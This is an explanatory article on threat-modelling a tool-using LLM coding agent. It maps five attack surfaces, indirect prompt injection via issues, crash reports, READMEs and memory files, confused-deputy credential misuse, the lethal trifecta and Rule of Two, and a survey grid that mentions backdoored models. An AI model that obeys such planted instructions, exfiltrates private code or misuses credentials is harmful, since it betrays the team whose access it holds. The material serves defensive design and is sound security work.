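# Mapping the attack surfaces of a tool-using LLM agent and the controls that guard them

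## What a tool-using agent is and where it can be attacked

A tool-using agent is a large language model (LLM) running in a loop inside ordinary software, called the harness. The harness treats some of the model's text as requests for action (open this file, run this command, fetch this page), carries them out and returns the results to the model. This makes agents useful for work like programming, but it also means that an attacker who tricks one may be able to use its permissions, whereas tricking a plain chatbot yields only bad text. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies issued joint guidance on adopting agents carefully. The new risks listed in CISA's announcement include gaps in accountability and privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains rights that nobody meant to grant.

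Security engineers usually start on such a system by identifying its *attack surface*. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this as every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, change something or get data out. Formal metrics for the size of an attack surface exist, but a plain list is enough to begin with.

One example of a tool-using agent is a coding assistant that serves a small software team. It reads the developers' requests, issue text (bug reports and feature requests that people file against the project), events from an error tracker (a service that collects crash reports from the team's running product), web pages, and a memory file that it keeps between sessions. It can run shell commands, make outbound network requests, and write to the memory file. It can also call other services with two credentials,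 a token for the team's code repository and a key for its cloud account. It also keeps a log.

### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks this assistant why the checkout page crashes for some customers. The assistant works the same way as Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI handles a request.

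The harness first builds the model's input. In Codex, this is a list that contains definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the limits on what a command may read, write and contact), the user's standing instructions, a note of the current directory and, last, the developer's question. Each message has one of four roles, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant.

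The model then either gives a final reply, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call. The request is only text in a fixed format, with the name of a tool and some arguments, and nothing has happened on the machine yet.

Ordinary code can still refuse the call before the harness executes it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) builds a whole harness around this step. Its permission function maps every call the model proposes to allow, prompt or deny, where "prompt" means that someone has to confirm the call first. Calls to unknown tools fail.

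Finally, the harness appends the call's output to the input and queries the model again. For the checkout bug, the first call might fetch the crash reports, the second open a source file, and the third run the tests. Bolin notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of such calls.

Each new input normally begins with the entire previous input, and the developer's next question is added at the end. OpenAI does this partly for speed, because it can reuse earlier computation. As a result, a hostile sentence that came in with the second call is still in the input at the fortieth. When the input grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that represents the conversation so far. An early version used a summary written by the model, which could in principle include a planted instruction.

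### One channel for instructions and data

All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments into which software cuts text (unrelated to the repository token). The sequence includes both the developer's question and the text of any issue the assistant has just opened. Combining instructions and data in this way has long caused security problems. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) places prompt injection in the same family as the buffer overflow, where an overlong string of data turns into computer commands, and SQL injection, where an attacker mixes malicious code into database entries.

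In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two gives web developers false comfort. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by preventing the database engine from interpreting a user's input as an instruction, whatever the input contains. An LLM can't be fixed this way because it has no internal separation between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Developers can mark passages as data, or train a model to prioritise its real instructions, but these measures only make confusion rarer. Message roles seem to have the same limit, since in Bolin's description a role indicates how much weight a piece of content should have, which doesn't strictly separate instructions from data. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt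 injection.

In indirect prompt injection, the variant that matters most for agents, an attacker plants an instruction in content that the agent will read later while working for an innocent user. This differs from direct injection, where a hostile user types the instruction. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) demonstrated the indirect kind against Bing's GPT-4 chat and other systems in *Not what you've signed up for*. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem in terms of authority. Let $G_u$ be the user's task, $X_e$ the external content that the agent consults during the task, and $M_a \subset X_e$ the part an attacker controls. Only the user has the right to direct the agent, but $M_a$ arrives in the same input as $G_u$, and if the model acts on it, the attacker gains influence without authority. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) similarly treats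 the prompt as trusted and everything a tool returns, including retrieved documents and web pages, as untrusted.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a scenario very close to the example assistant. A user asks a coding assistant to find trending Python projects and set one up locally. The assistant picks a project whose README file contains a line telling AI systems to download and run a program. A careless harness passes the whole file to the model, the model requests the shell command, and the harness runs it. The assistant made two separate mistakes: it trusted the file, and it ran the command without checking it. A defender who cannot prevent the first can still guard against the second. Experiments can measure how often a model follows such a line (the attack success rate), but for design purposes *SoK* advises operators to assume that the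 model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

### The five surfaces

Tool output is any text or data that a tool returns to the model, and attackers would mainly use it to insert content. The example assistant receives issue text, error-tracker events and web pages this way. The error tracker is easy to overlook. A crash report can contain whatever a customer typed into the form that crashed, so a stranger's words can reach the model through a service the team trusts. Tool descriptions pose a similar risk, because the model needs to read them to know what it can call. Jin and colleagues list hidden instructions in a description as a separate threat, called tool poisoning. The descriptions the model receives can also change, because, according to Bolin, servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, can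 change the list of tools they provide while running.

A shell tool lets the agent run operating-system commands. Anyone who steers the model can attempt whatever the agent's account can do within its sandbox, such as reading and deleting files, installing packages, or sending data to an outside address. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that, in classical security terms, the LLM is an untrusted code generator, and something has to validate its output before execution. The shell is also an entry point for attacks, because the output of every command goes back into the model's input.

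Session memory is the state that the agent or its harness stores and loads again later. In the example assistant this is the memory file, but session memory can also include retrieved notes and standing instruction files. An attacker who gets a false note into it influences future sessions, long after the web page or issue that carried the attack is gone. Attackers can also extract information from memory. Jin and colleagues include among their threats memory that exposes sensitive information from one task during a later one.

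Credentials are the tokens, keys and passwords that let an agent act on other services. An attacker can steal them or get the agent to use them. A stolen cloud key works from the attacker's own machine, where the team's agent log records nothing, whereas misuse through the agent should at least leave a tool call in that log. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that users commonly keep an agent's credentials in a file named .env, on the same device as its memory, and that any tool the user installs inherits the agent's access to those files. The damage depends on what the credential permits. A repository token that can only read one project is a much smaller loss than a cloud key that can start servers at the team's expense.

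Observability means the logs, traces and alerts from which people can reconstruct what the agent read, decided and did. Jin and colleagues set a useful minimum for the trace of each tool call that the harness executes. It should contain the permission decision, then the start of the call, then its completion or failure. An attacker may want to delete, falsify or steal these records, or stop the harness from making them. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. A log that complete will contain any secret that passed through the input. Redaction reduces this risk, but it can remove text that an investigator later needs.

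The system both writes and reads its memory and logs, so each can be the target of one attack and the entry point of the next. For example, the assistant might read a hostile issue on Monday and save a "lesson" from it to the memory file. On Tuesday the harness loads that file into a fresh input, where the lesson looks like the team's own notes and nothing marks it as a stranger's text. The harness also records outside text in logs. A developer may later read a log, or ask the assistant to read it and explain a failure, in which case the log becomes tool output. Jin and colleagues list audit logs among the assets to protect but not among the sources of hostile input, though a log that the agent opens with a tool would presumably fall under their category of tool responses.

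### Who might attack

Dehghantanha and Homayoun announce four classes of adversary and then describe five. All five apply to the example assistant.

A provider of malicious content can attack the agent without using it. They file an issue, trigger a crash report or publish a web page, then wait for the assistant to read it. This attacker probably has the least work to do against the example team, particularly if strangers can file issues.

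The supplier of a malicious tool or package can attack more directly, because the tool can contain hostile code. Once that code is running, the attacker no longer needs to manipulate the model. Hu and colleagues give three conditions for success: the user installs the tool, the agent selects it for some task, and its code does the harm. They assume the attacker doesn't know which agent the victim runs or what tasks the victim gives it.

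A compromised service is one the agent had good reason to rely on until an attacker took it over. If that happens to the error tracker, hostile events arrive from the right address over an authenticated connection, so checking where the data came from does not help much.

An insider has direct access to configuration, prompts and secrets, and can switch off the sandbox or the log before doing anything else. The insider threat includes carelessness as well as malice, because a developer who disables a confirmation step to meet a deadline creates the same vulnerability as one who does it maliciously.

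The last attacker is an outsider who can use the agent's interface and types the instructions directly. A team that keeps its assistant private may have little to fear from this attacker, but an assistant that answers anyone who mentions it in a public issue gives outsiders that access.

The list omits the model itself because Jin and colleagues treat it as an unreliable component rather than a malicious party. In their view, attackers can manipulate the model, and it can also make unsafe choices on its own. Many of the same controls apply in either case, because a permission check at the point of execution examines the proposed command regardless of what led the model to propose it.

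### Boundaries, controls and gaps

A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the example of the boundary between the public internet and a private network, and notes that a system may need to validate or block data that crosses such a boundary. The example assistant has one boundary where issue text enters the model's input and another where the model's proposed command reaches the shell. Controls are usually placed at these boundaries.

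NIST's *security control* entry defines a control as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Some controls prevent an attack, as when the harness blocks a forbidden command. Others limit the damage, such as a sandbox or a token that works for only one repository. Others detect attacks. David C suggests an alert on failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several tries to get an injection right and the alert may catch them before they succeed. A control doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. Microsoft counts a measure as useful if it makes an attack take more effort or gives defenders more time.

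For agents, David C emphasizes safeguards outside the model most, in ordinary deterministic code, because the model is "inherently confusable". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an older name for a privileged program that somebody with fewer rights talks into acting for them. He quotes with approval the rule that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. The rule is attractively simple, but under it the example assistant would lose its shell and its cloud key as soon as it opened a stranger's bug report, and fixing bugs from such reports is a large part of its job. A team that relaxes the rule to keep the assistant useful accepts some risk.

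NIST's *residual risk* entry defines the term roughly as the risk that remains after controls are applied. David C wants organisations to treat prompt injection as a permanent residual risk, and to consider not using an LLM where they cannot tolerate that risk.

A control gap is a surface, or a path from an entry point to a harmful action, whose control is missing, switched off, untested or known to fail. Unlike residual risk, which a team has examined and accepted, a control gap has usually not been examined. A control-gap map is a table that pairs each surface and path with its control, the evidence for that control and the remaining gap. "Control-gap map" is a working term, not a standardised one. In related official work, NIST has proposed versions of its general catalogue of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

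Listing paths one by one is useful because a control often covers less than its name suggests. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. A team that recorded "sandbox: on" for the whole agent would not know whether its MCP tools had any guardrails.

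## Listing the surfaces from the design

Design analysis uses an agent's configuration and a diagram to show which attack paths exist before anyone attacks the agent, even in a test. If the example assistant can't reach the network, a hostile issue can't make it post private code anywhere, however persuasive the issue is. Design analysis doesn't show how often the model would obey the issue, or whether the code that blocks the network has a bug. It also requires a complete list of what the agent can do, because one forgotten tool can open a path that the team believed was closed.

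### From an inventory to pairs

1. **Take an inventory.** The team writes down every tool the agent can call, every store it reads or writes, every identity it can act under and every log. The example assistant's identities include its repository token and its cloud key, but also the operating-system account under which its shell runs, which is easy to forget because nobody issued it as a credential. Its logs include the harness's own and any that the repository host and cloud provider keep.

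2. **Draw the data flows.** Each arrow is a route that data can take, including the routes back into the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun label each arrow with the technique an attacker would use there and what the attacker would need beforehand. They also mark the arrows that a defence could cut.

3. **Mark the trust boundaries.** This means deciding which parts have to be trustworthy for anything else to work. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the system prompt, the secret store and the machinery that runs and confines tools. They exclude user input, outside content and tool output. They also trust a company's private document index, but the assistant's memory file doesn't deserve the same treatment, because the assistant writes to it after reading strangers' text.

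4. **List sources and sinks.** A source is a channel through which untrusted content enters, and a sink is an action that can do harm. The assistant has four sources (issue text, error events, web pages and the memory file) and four sinks (a shell command, a network request, a memory write and a call that uses a credential).

5. **Pair every source with every sink.** Four times four gives 16 pairs, and each needs a control or a reason why it doesn't.

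Published threat catalogues are a useful check on the finished list, though they can't tell a team which tools its own agent has.

### What the classic metric gets right

Researchers measured attack surfaces long before LLM agents existed. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) compared two email servers and two file-transfer servers in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*. Manadhata and Wing (2011) later published the idea in a software-engineering journal, in *An Attack Surface Metric*.

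The 2007 version covers three kinds of resource. Methods are pieces of a program's code that receive data from outside or send it out. Channels are connections, such as network sockets. Data items are things like configuration files, which persist between runs and which an attacker may be able to read or change. A plain count would treat all of these as equally dangerous, so Manadhata and colleagues weight each one by its damage potential divided by the effort of using it. They estimate damage from a method's privilege, a channel's protocol or a data item's type, and effort from the access rights the attacker has to acquire first. If $M$, $C$ and $I$ are the sets of methods, channels and data items, and $der$ is the ratio, the attack surface is three sums:

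$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} der_m(m),\ \sum_{c \in C} der_c(c),\ \sum_{d \in I} der_d(d) \right\rangle$$

A method that runs as root, the Unix account with full privileges, adds more to the attack surface than one that runs as an ordinary user. The resulting measure is meant for comparing similar systems. It doesn't count bugs, but bugs in a system with a larger surface are probably easier to exploit and more damaging.

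Much of this applies to agents. The memory file is a persistent data item of the kind they describe. They also class a method that writes to a log file as an exit point, which supports keeping observability on the list of surfaces.

The metric is harder to apply when data reaches a method indirectly, through another method. Manadhata and colleagues could not find a tool to trace these indirect flows automatically. They identified some of them for the email servers and none for the file-transfer servers, so their measurements are underestimates. For an agent, tracing would rule out few flows anyway, because the same model reads every source and writes the arguments of every tool call. An analyst therefore has to assume that any source can influence any sink.

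An analyst also learns less from data types. In the 2007 scheme, a file is more dangerous than a Windows registry entry because a file can contain executable code. For an agent with a shell, an ordinary English sentence can have the same effect as code.

The other problem is that the sum counts each resource separately, whatever else the system contains, when the danger comes from how resources combine. A hostile web page can do little to an assistant that only prints answers, and a shell is much safer in an assistant that reads only its developer's words. Connecting a fifth source would give the example team's assistant four new paths but add only one term to the sum.

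The ratio of damage to effort is a good way to decide which source-sink pairs to look at first. Damage depends on the sink, and effort depends on the source. If strangers can file issues, the path from issue text to a credentialed call belongs near the top of the list. Effort also includes getting the model to comply, which depends on much more than access rights and which only experiments can estimate.

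### The confused deputy

The damage at a sink depends on whose authority the agent uses there. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics and wrote them to a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

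Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because customers have good reasons to want output there. It can't refuse to write to its own directory either, since someone with proper access might want output there. A special check for the billing file would miss other sensitive files. The code was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission.

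Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some of its applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but a customer with no rights to the billing file could not give it one for that file.

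The example assistant is in much the same position as the compiler, because its credentials come from the team but its directions can come from anyone whose text it reads. Jin and colleagues include the confused deputy in their table of threats to agents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly tells companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't determine what it may do there. The inventory should therefore record, next to each identity, whom the agent is supposed to use it for.

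Capabilities would help an agent less than they would have helped Hardy's compiler, though. The compiler was ordinary code, so its programmers could make it use the customer's capability for the customer's output every time. If a model has two capabilities in the same session, an attacker may be able to make it use the wrong one. The harness would have to limit which capabilities the model has before it reads anything untrusted. For example, it could start a bug-fixing session with a token for one branch of one repository and no cloud key.

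### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A quicker way to check an agent is to look for a dangerous combination of capabilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that gets the agent to send the data out.

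The example assistant has all three properties because it reads private code, reads issues written by strangers, and can make network requests. Removing the network-request tool wouldn't be enough, because the shell can probably reach the network. The repository token may also let the assistant publish private code in a pull request (a proposed change that others can read). Willison describes an exploit of this kind against GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues, access private repositories and open pull requests.

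He lists 17 products and services in which researchers had reported such attacks. In most cases the vendor closed the route by which the data left. That does little for people who combine tools from different suppliers, since no single vendor controls the combination. He also distrusts filters claimed to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

The trifecta's main limitation is that it covers only data theft. An agent that can't send anything out can still delete a database. Willison (2025) acknowledges this in *New prompt injection papers* and credits Meta with a broader rule.

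Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, within a session, an agent have no more than two of the following properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously. Meta wants a person to approve its actions, or some other reliable check on them.

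Meta modelled this on a rule for the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*. Under that rule, browser code should combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. This made sense for a browser because safer languages largely prevent memory corruption, which was the obvious cause of all but about 5 of 130 public critical bugs as of March 2019, according to Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*. Browser engineers can change the language without removing features, but agent developers have a harder choice because users may want all three things on Meta's list.

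The example assistant also fails this test, and each way of passing it has a drawback. The team could allow only trusted input, as in Meta's example of an internal coding agent that filters everything it reads by author. But crash reports contain text from customers, so the assistant would lose most of the value of its error tracker.

Removing sensitive access is harder. Meta's diagram lists source code as sensitive, so an assistant working on a private repository has sensitive access as soon as it opens a file. An open-source project might remove that access by running the assistant in a disposable sandbox with no credentials.

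That leaves supervising every change and every outside communication, which seems the most realistic choice for this team. It could still be tedious, since one turn can involve hundreds of tool calls and many shell commands change something. Meta mentions users who confirm warnings blindly.

Meta also allows an agent to switch configurations during a session. The assistant could research a library on the web with no access to private code, then permanently lose outside communication and open the repository. This would work for a well-planned task, but debugging often involves going back and forth between the web and the repository.

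Meta's diagram originally marked agents as "safe" if they read untrusted input and can change state but have no sensitive access. Willison objected that such agents can still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so these agents could only change things that don't matter, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply is reasonable, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what a team calls sensitive. A developer who thinks of the laptop as merely the place where the agent runs could easily fail to count it as sensitive.

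Session memory can also get untrusted text past the rule, because the rule applies to one session at a time. If Monday's session has no sensitive access, and Tuesday's has the cloud key but reads only trusted input apart from the memory file, neither appears to have all three properties. Yet the "lesson" planted on Monday still reaches the session with the key. To prevent this, the team has to treat the memory file as untrusted input whenever untrusted text could have influenced it. Information-flow defences apply the same idea more generally by tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go.

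Meta presents the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which seems right. The rule gives teams a good reason to stop a bad design early, but a team that has decided it needs all three properties can learn little from it about where to put the controls.

### Counting the steps to a privileged action

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a number for how close an attacker is to doing harm, the *privilege-escalation distance* (PED). It is computed on the data-flow graph $G$, where $U$ is the set of untrusted inputs and $\Pi$ the set of privileged actions:

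$$\mathrm{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} \mathrm{dist}_G(u, \pi)$$

Here $\mathrm{dist}_G(u, \pi)$ is the length of the shortest directed path from input $u$ to action $\pi$, where each arrow normally counts as one. PED is the smallest of these lengths over all pairs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun interpret a higher PED as more barriers for the attacker.

For the example assistant, $U$ is the set of four sources and $\Pi$ is the set of four sinks. Issue text enters the model's input, the model produces a tool request, and the harness runs the request as a shell command, which makes three steps. The other source-sink pairs also take three steps, so PED is 3.

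Now the team adds an approval gate that requires a developer to confirm each shell command. The path from issue text to the shell grows to four steps, but PED stays at 3 because an attacker can still trigger a network request in three. PED rises to 4 only when the gate covers all four sinks. This is a strength of the measure, since guarding only one sink doesn't raise the score.

PED's weakness is that it counts barriers but ignores how strong they are. A developer who clicks "yes" without looking adds one step, the same as a developer who reads every command. The first three steps aren't really barriers, since nothing at those points blocks anything.

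A hypothetical example shows how much this can hide. Suppose the model follows a planted instruction half the time, a careful developer approves 10% of harmful actions, and a careless one approves 99%.

| Set-up | PED | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 3 | 50% |
| Gate on the shell only | 3 | 50%, through another sink |
| Gate on all four sinks, careless developer | 4 | 49.5% |
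| Gate on all four sinks, careful developer | 4 | 5% |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also allow arrows to have other weights. One option is to give each arrow the weight $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that an attack gets past that point. Adding weights is then equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to succeed. With the numbers above, the careless gate adds about 0.01 and the careful one about 2.3. But a diagram doesn't show these probabilities, which would change as attackers adapted or approvers got tired.

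A long path isn't necessarily safe either. The route from Monday's issue through the memory file to Tuesday's shell command has about twice as many steps as the direct route. PED excludes it because a shorter route exists, but the longer attack may well be harder to notice.

### The sixteen pairs

Listing every pair avoids this problem because it doesn't reduce the design to its shortest path. The table gives one possible harm for each pair in the example assistant.

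| Source | Shell command | Network request | Memory write | Credentialed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Issue text** | A stranger's "setup step" runs on the team's machine | Private code leaves inside a web request | A false project rule persists | The repository token publishes private code |
| **Error events** | A fake diagnostic command deletes files | Other customers' crash data goes to an outsider | A wrong explanation of a bug becomes accepted | The cloud key changes the live service |
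| **Web pages** | The assistant installs a malicious package | The page's owner receives secrets in a follow-up request | Bad advice about a library persists | The cloud key starts expensive servers |
| **Memory file** | A planted habit repeats in later sessions | Each new session sends data to the same address | A planted note copies itself into new notes | An old note directs the use of a new token |

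Some of these pairs are more likely than others. To use a web page, an attacker has to get the assistant to visit it. To use the memory file, they usually have to get something into it first through one of the other three sources. But a team shouldn't drop a pair because it seems unlikely, at least until someone has written down why it is unlikely.

A single control can cover a whole column. A sandbox that stops every shell command from reading secrets works no matter which source prompted the command. A control on a source applies across a row. If the harness accepts issues only from team members, attacks through all four pairs in the first row become much less likely, though a team member could still paste in a stranger's text.

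The assistant can also use one sink to bypass the control on another. A team might put an allow-list (a list of permitted addresses) on the network-request tool and consider that column finished. But if the shell can open its own network connections, the assistant can use a shell command to reach an address the list blocks. To find such gaps, the team has to ask, for each sink, whether another sink can produce the same effect.

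Attackers can also chain pairs together. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a "cross-tool pivot", where an attacker uses one tool to set up the use of another and each step looks harmless by itself. In the example assistant, any pair that ends in a memory write can lead into any pair that starts from the memory file. Similarly, a shell command can write a file that the assistant reads later. Treating command output as a separate source would give five sources and 20 pairs.

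Each pair also needs a check that an investigator could reconstruct what happened from the log. The minimum trace from Jin and colleagues covers the sink by recording a permission decision, a start and an outcome for each call, but it doesn't necessarily identify the text that led to the call. For the pair of issue text and shell command, the log would have to contain the command, the issue's number and the issue's text as it was when the assistant read it, since the attacker may edit the issue afterwards.

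Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend append-only logs that are kept on a separate machine, can't be modified by agents or tools, and include a hash of each tool's arguments and result. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. It can show that an issue has changed since the assistant read it, but an investigator can't recover the old text from it. Storing the full text solves this but may copy secrets into the log.

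Memory makes the log check harder. If text in an issue on Monday plants a note in memory that causes a credentialed call on Tuesday, Tuesday's log may show that the harness loaded the memory file before the call, but not show the issue. Somebody could trace the call back to the issue only if the memory file included each note's source.

Logging is also weak for shell commands. The harness can log that the assistant ran a script, but the script may open files and contact servers without making any tool calls. Those actions go unrecorded unless the operating system or the network logs them.

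### The blank map

The control-gap map puts all of this into one table with six columns.

*Surface or path* names the row. Each of the five surfaces gets a row because some attacks don't fit a source-sink pair. For example, an attacker can steal the cloud key from a file or delete the log without sending the model any text. The 16 source-sink pairs can start as four rows, one per sink, but the team should split a row whenever a control works for some sources and not others.

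*Asset* is what the attacker could damage or take, such as private code, customer data or the cloud budget. *Control* is the specific measure that should prevent, limit or detect that damage or theft. An entry such as "security settings" would be too vague to test.

*What enforces it* has four possible answers. Suppose the team wants to keep the assistant from pushing unreviewed code to the repository's main branch. It could put that rule in the standing instructions, but then only the model enforces it, and an attacker may get the model to ignore it. The harness could deny the push tool, but the assistant might run the same push from the shell. The operating system could block the shell's connection to the repository host, which would cover any program a command starts, but not an attacker who has copied the token to another machine. Or the repository host, a remote service, could reject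 the push itself. That works wherever the token is, as long as the token can't also change the host's settings.

An approval gate belongs under the harness, because the harness waits for the answer. The next column covers how carefully people read the requests.

*Evidence* is the reason to believe that the control works, with a date and software version because agents change quickly. After a design analysis, the accurate entry is usually "design only". *Gap* starts as "untested" for every control that exists and "missing" where there is none. If the log check finds that the record of the path is missing or incomplete, that goes here too.

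| Surface or path | Asset | Control | What enforces it (model, harness, operating system or remote service) | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | | | | | |
| Shell tool | | | | | |
| Session memory | | | | | |
| Credentials | | | | | |
| Observability | | | | | |
| Any source → shell command | | | | | |
| Any source → network request | | | | | |
| Any source → memory write | | | | | |
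| Any source → credentialed call | | | | | |

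## What surveys and published threat catalogues cover

A team can use published surveys and threat catalogues to find attack surfaces missing from its own list. The surveys collect the attacks and defences that researchers have studied. The catalogues name kinds of attack and often suggest controls. Neither shows whether the example team's sandbox works, because the people who wrote them haven't tested it.

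### Chu's grid of attacks and defences

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers by the part of an agent they concern and by how long an attack takes to do its harm. The papers came from a search that covered January 2021 to April 2026 and returned 1,634 records. The parts are seven layers, from the model itself up to logging and accountability. There are four time scales:

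- T1: the harm happens within a single call to the model.
- T2: it happens later in the same session.
- T3: the attacker's text enters memory in one session and does its harm in another.
- T4: session boundaries don't matter, either because someone hid a backdoor in the model's training or because the agent's behaviour drifts gradually without any planted instruction.

When the example assistant saves a "lesson" from a hostile issue on Monday and follows it on Tuesday, that is a T3 attack.

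The table gives the number of papers in each cell. Chu found no published defence for the cells in bold. Some papers count in several cells, so the numbers add up to 144.

| Layer | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation (the trained model) | 13 | **9** | **4** | **6** |
| Cognitive (plans and reasoning) | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | **3** |
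| Coordination (between agents) | 7 | 4 | 3 | **1** |
| Ecosystem (outside tools, packages and models) | 8 | 3 | **1** | **0** |
| Governance (logs and accountability) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Seven of the 28 cells have no defence. According to Chu, three of the seven contain documented attacks: tool execution at T4, coordination at T4 and ecosystem at T3. That looks like an undercount, because Chu also lists a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in two more of the seven, the foundation layer's T3 and T4 cells. The study trained models with hidden triggers that survived safety training, which brings the total to at least five. The total could be higher, but the cell counts combine attacks, defences and benchmarks, so a count above zero doesn't prove that anyone has demonstrated an attack.

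The other 21 cells may not be well defended either, because Chu counts a cell as covered if published work claims to cover it, whether or not the claim has been tested. For T3 attacks on tool execution, the only defence Chu counts is human review. None of the ten security benchmarks Chu examined tests T3 or T4 attacks, so no common test exists for comparing defences against these attacks.

An empty cell is also hard to interpret, because Chu's search left out most conference talks, vendor advisories and red-team reports, and companies may well use defences that the grid lacks. The grid is also a poor fit for controls that limit damage. Chu lists sandboxes only for T1 and T2, but a sandbox that stops shell commands from reading the cloud key works no matter how long ago the attacker planted the instruction.

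Chu assigned every paper to its cells without a second coder to check for agreement. Chu doesn't claim any single count is accurate to better than plus or minus one, and two of the three cells with "documented attacks" contain only one paper each. Some figures also conflict. Chu lists three papers in the T4 cell for tool execution in one place and two in another, and lists two defences in the T4 cell for governance in one place and none in another.

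The broad pattern is more reliable than the counts in individual cells. The T3 and T4 cells for coordination, ecosystem and governance together hold only 9 of the 144 entries (6.3%), and that share stayed below 9% when Chu removed papers or moved entries at random. Chu adds that these neglected cells contain the most severe threats. That may be true, but the survey has no method for scoring severity.

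At least four names in the survey's text don't match its reference list, so anyone who wants to reuse a number from it should check the original paper first. For example, Chu credits "Garcia et al." with the finding that every agent framework they evaluated loses at least 30% of the causal evidence needed for an audit. This would matter a lot for observability, but the reference is to a paper by Zhang, Nian and Zhao about a security analysis system.

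### Can a control at one layer detect an attack at another?

Chu offers a proof that it can't. Suppose a control $d$ reads data from only one layer, and an attack $a$ changes data only at a different layer. Then

$$\Pr[d \text{ alerts} \mid a] = \Pr[d \text{ alerts} \mid \text{no attack}]$$

The control receives the same data with or without the attack, so it cannot detect the attack. This proof is correct, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions. Its practical importance depends on how often real attacks and controls satisfy them.

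Chu says that dangerous attacks often span several layers, and that the theorem doesn't cover them. When a hostile issue leads the example assistant to run a command, the attacker's text arrives as tool output, changes the model's plan and produces a shell request. A permission check can catch the attack at that last step without inspecting the issue.

The layers aren't as separate as the proof requires. Chu puts token sequences in the foundation layer and structured tool results in the tool layer. But the harness converts tool results into tokens before the model reads them, so a filter on the model's complete input would cover both.

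The theorem also covers only detection. A repository token that can only read one project limits the damage from an attack at any layer, even though it detects nothing. Chu's practical conclusion that an attacker can exploit any layer that lacks its own defence therefore seems too strong as a general rule.

The theorem is a good reason to ask what data each control in the map reads. A check on shell commands can't detect that a stranger's note in the memory file prompted the command. If the stranger writes only that the project no longer validates some user input, the assistant may write insecure code without running a suspicious command, and a team that relied on the shell check to protect its memory file would miss the attack.

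Chu also claims that every documented attack on the tool layer has the same cause, which is that the harness adds tool output to the model's input without marking how far to trust it. This explains indirect prompt injection well, but not all the papers Chu puts in that layer, some of which cover agents that break into other people's software on instruction. A label also wouldn't be enough if only the model read it, for the reasons David C gives. Ordinary code would have to act on the label, for instance by refusing calls that use credentials once the session contains a stranger's text.

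### Better evidence for attacks than for defences

Dehghantanha and Homayoun graded the sources in their systematization by how each was published:

| Grade | Kind of source |
|---|---|
| A | Peer-reviewed, with formal proofs or artifacts such as code |
| B | Peer-reviewed, without artifacts |
| C | Preprint or other informal publication by credible authors |
| D | Industry report or similar |

They found that the evidence for attacks is typically grade A or B, while most evaluations of defences are grade C. The difference is largest for defences against attacks that spread between agents or persist over an agent's lifetime.

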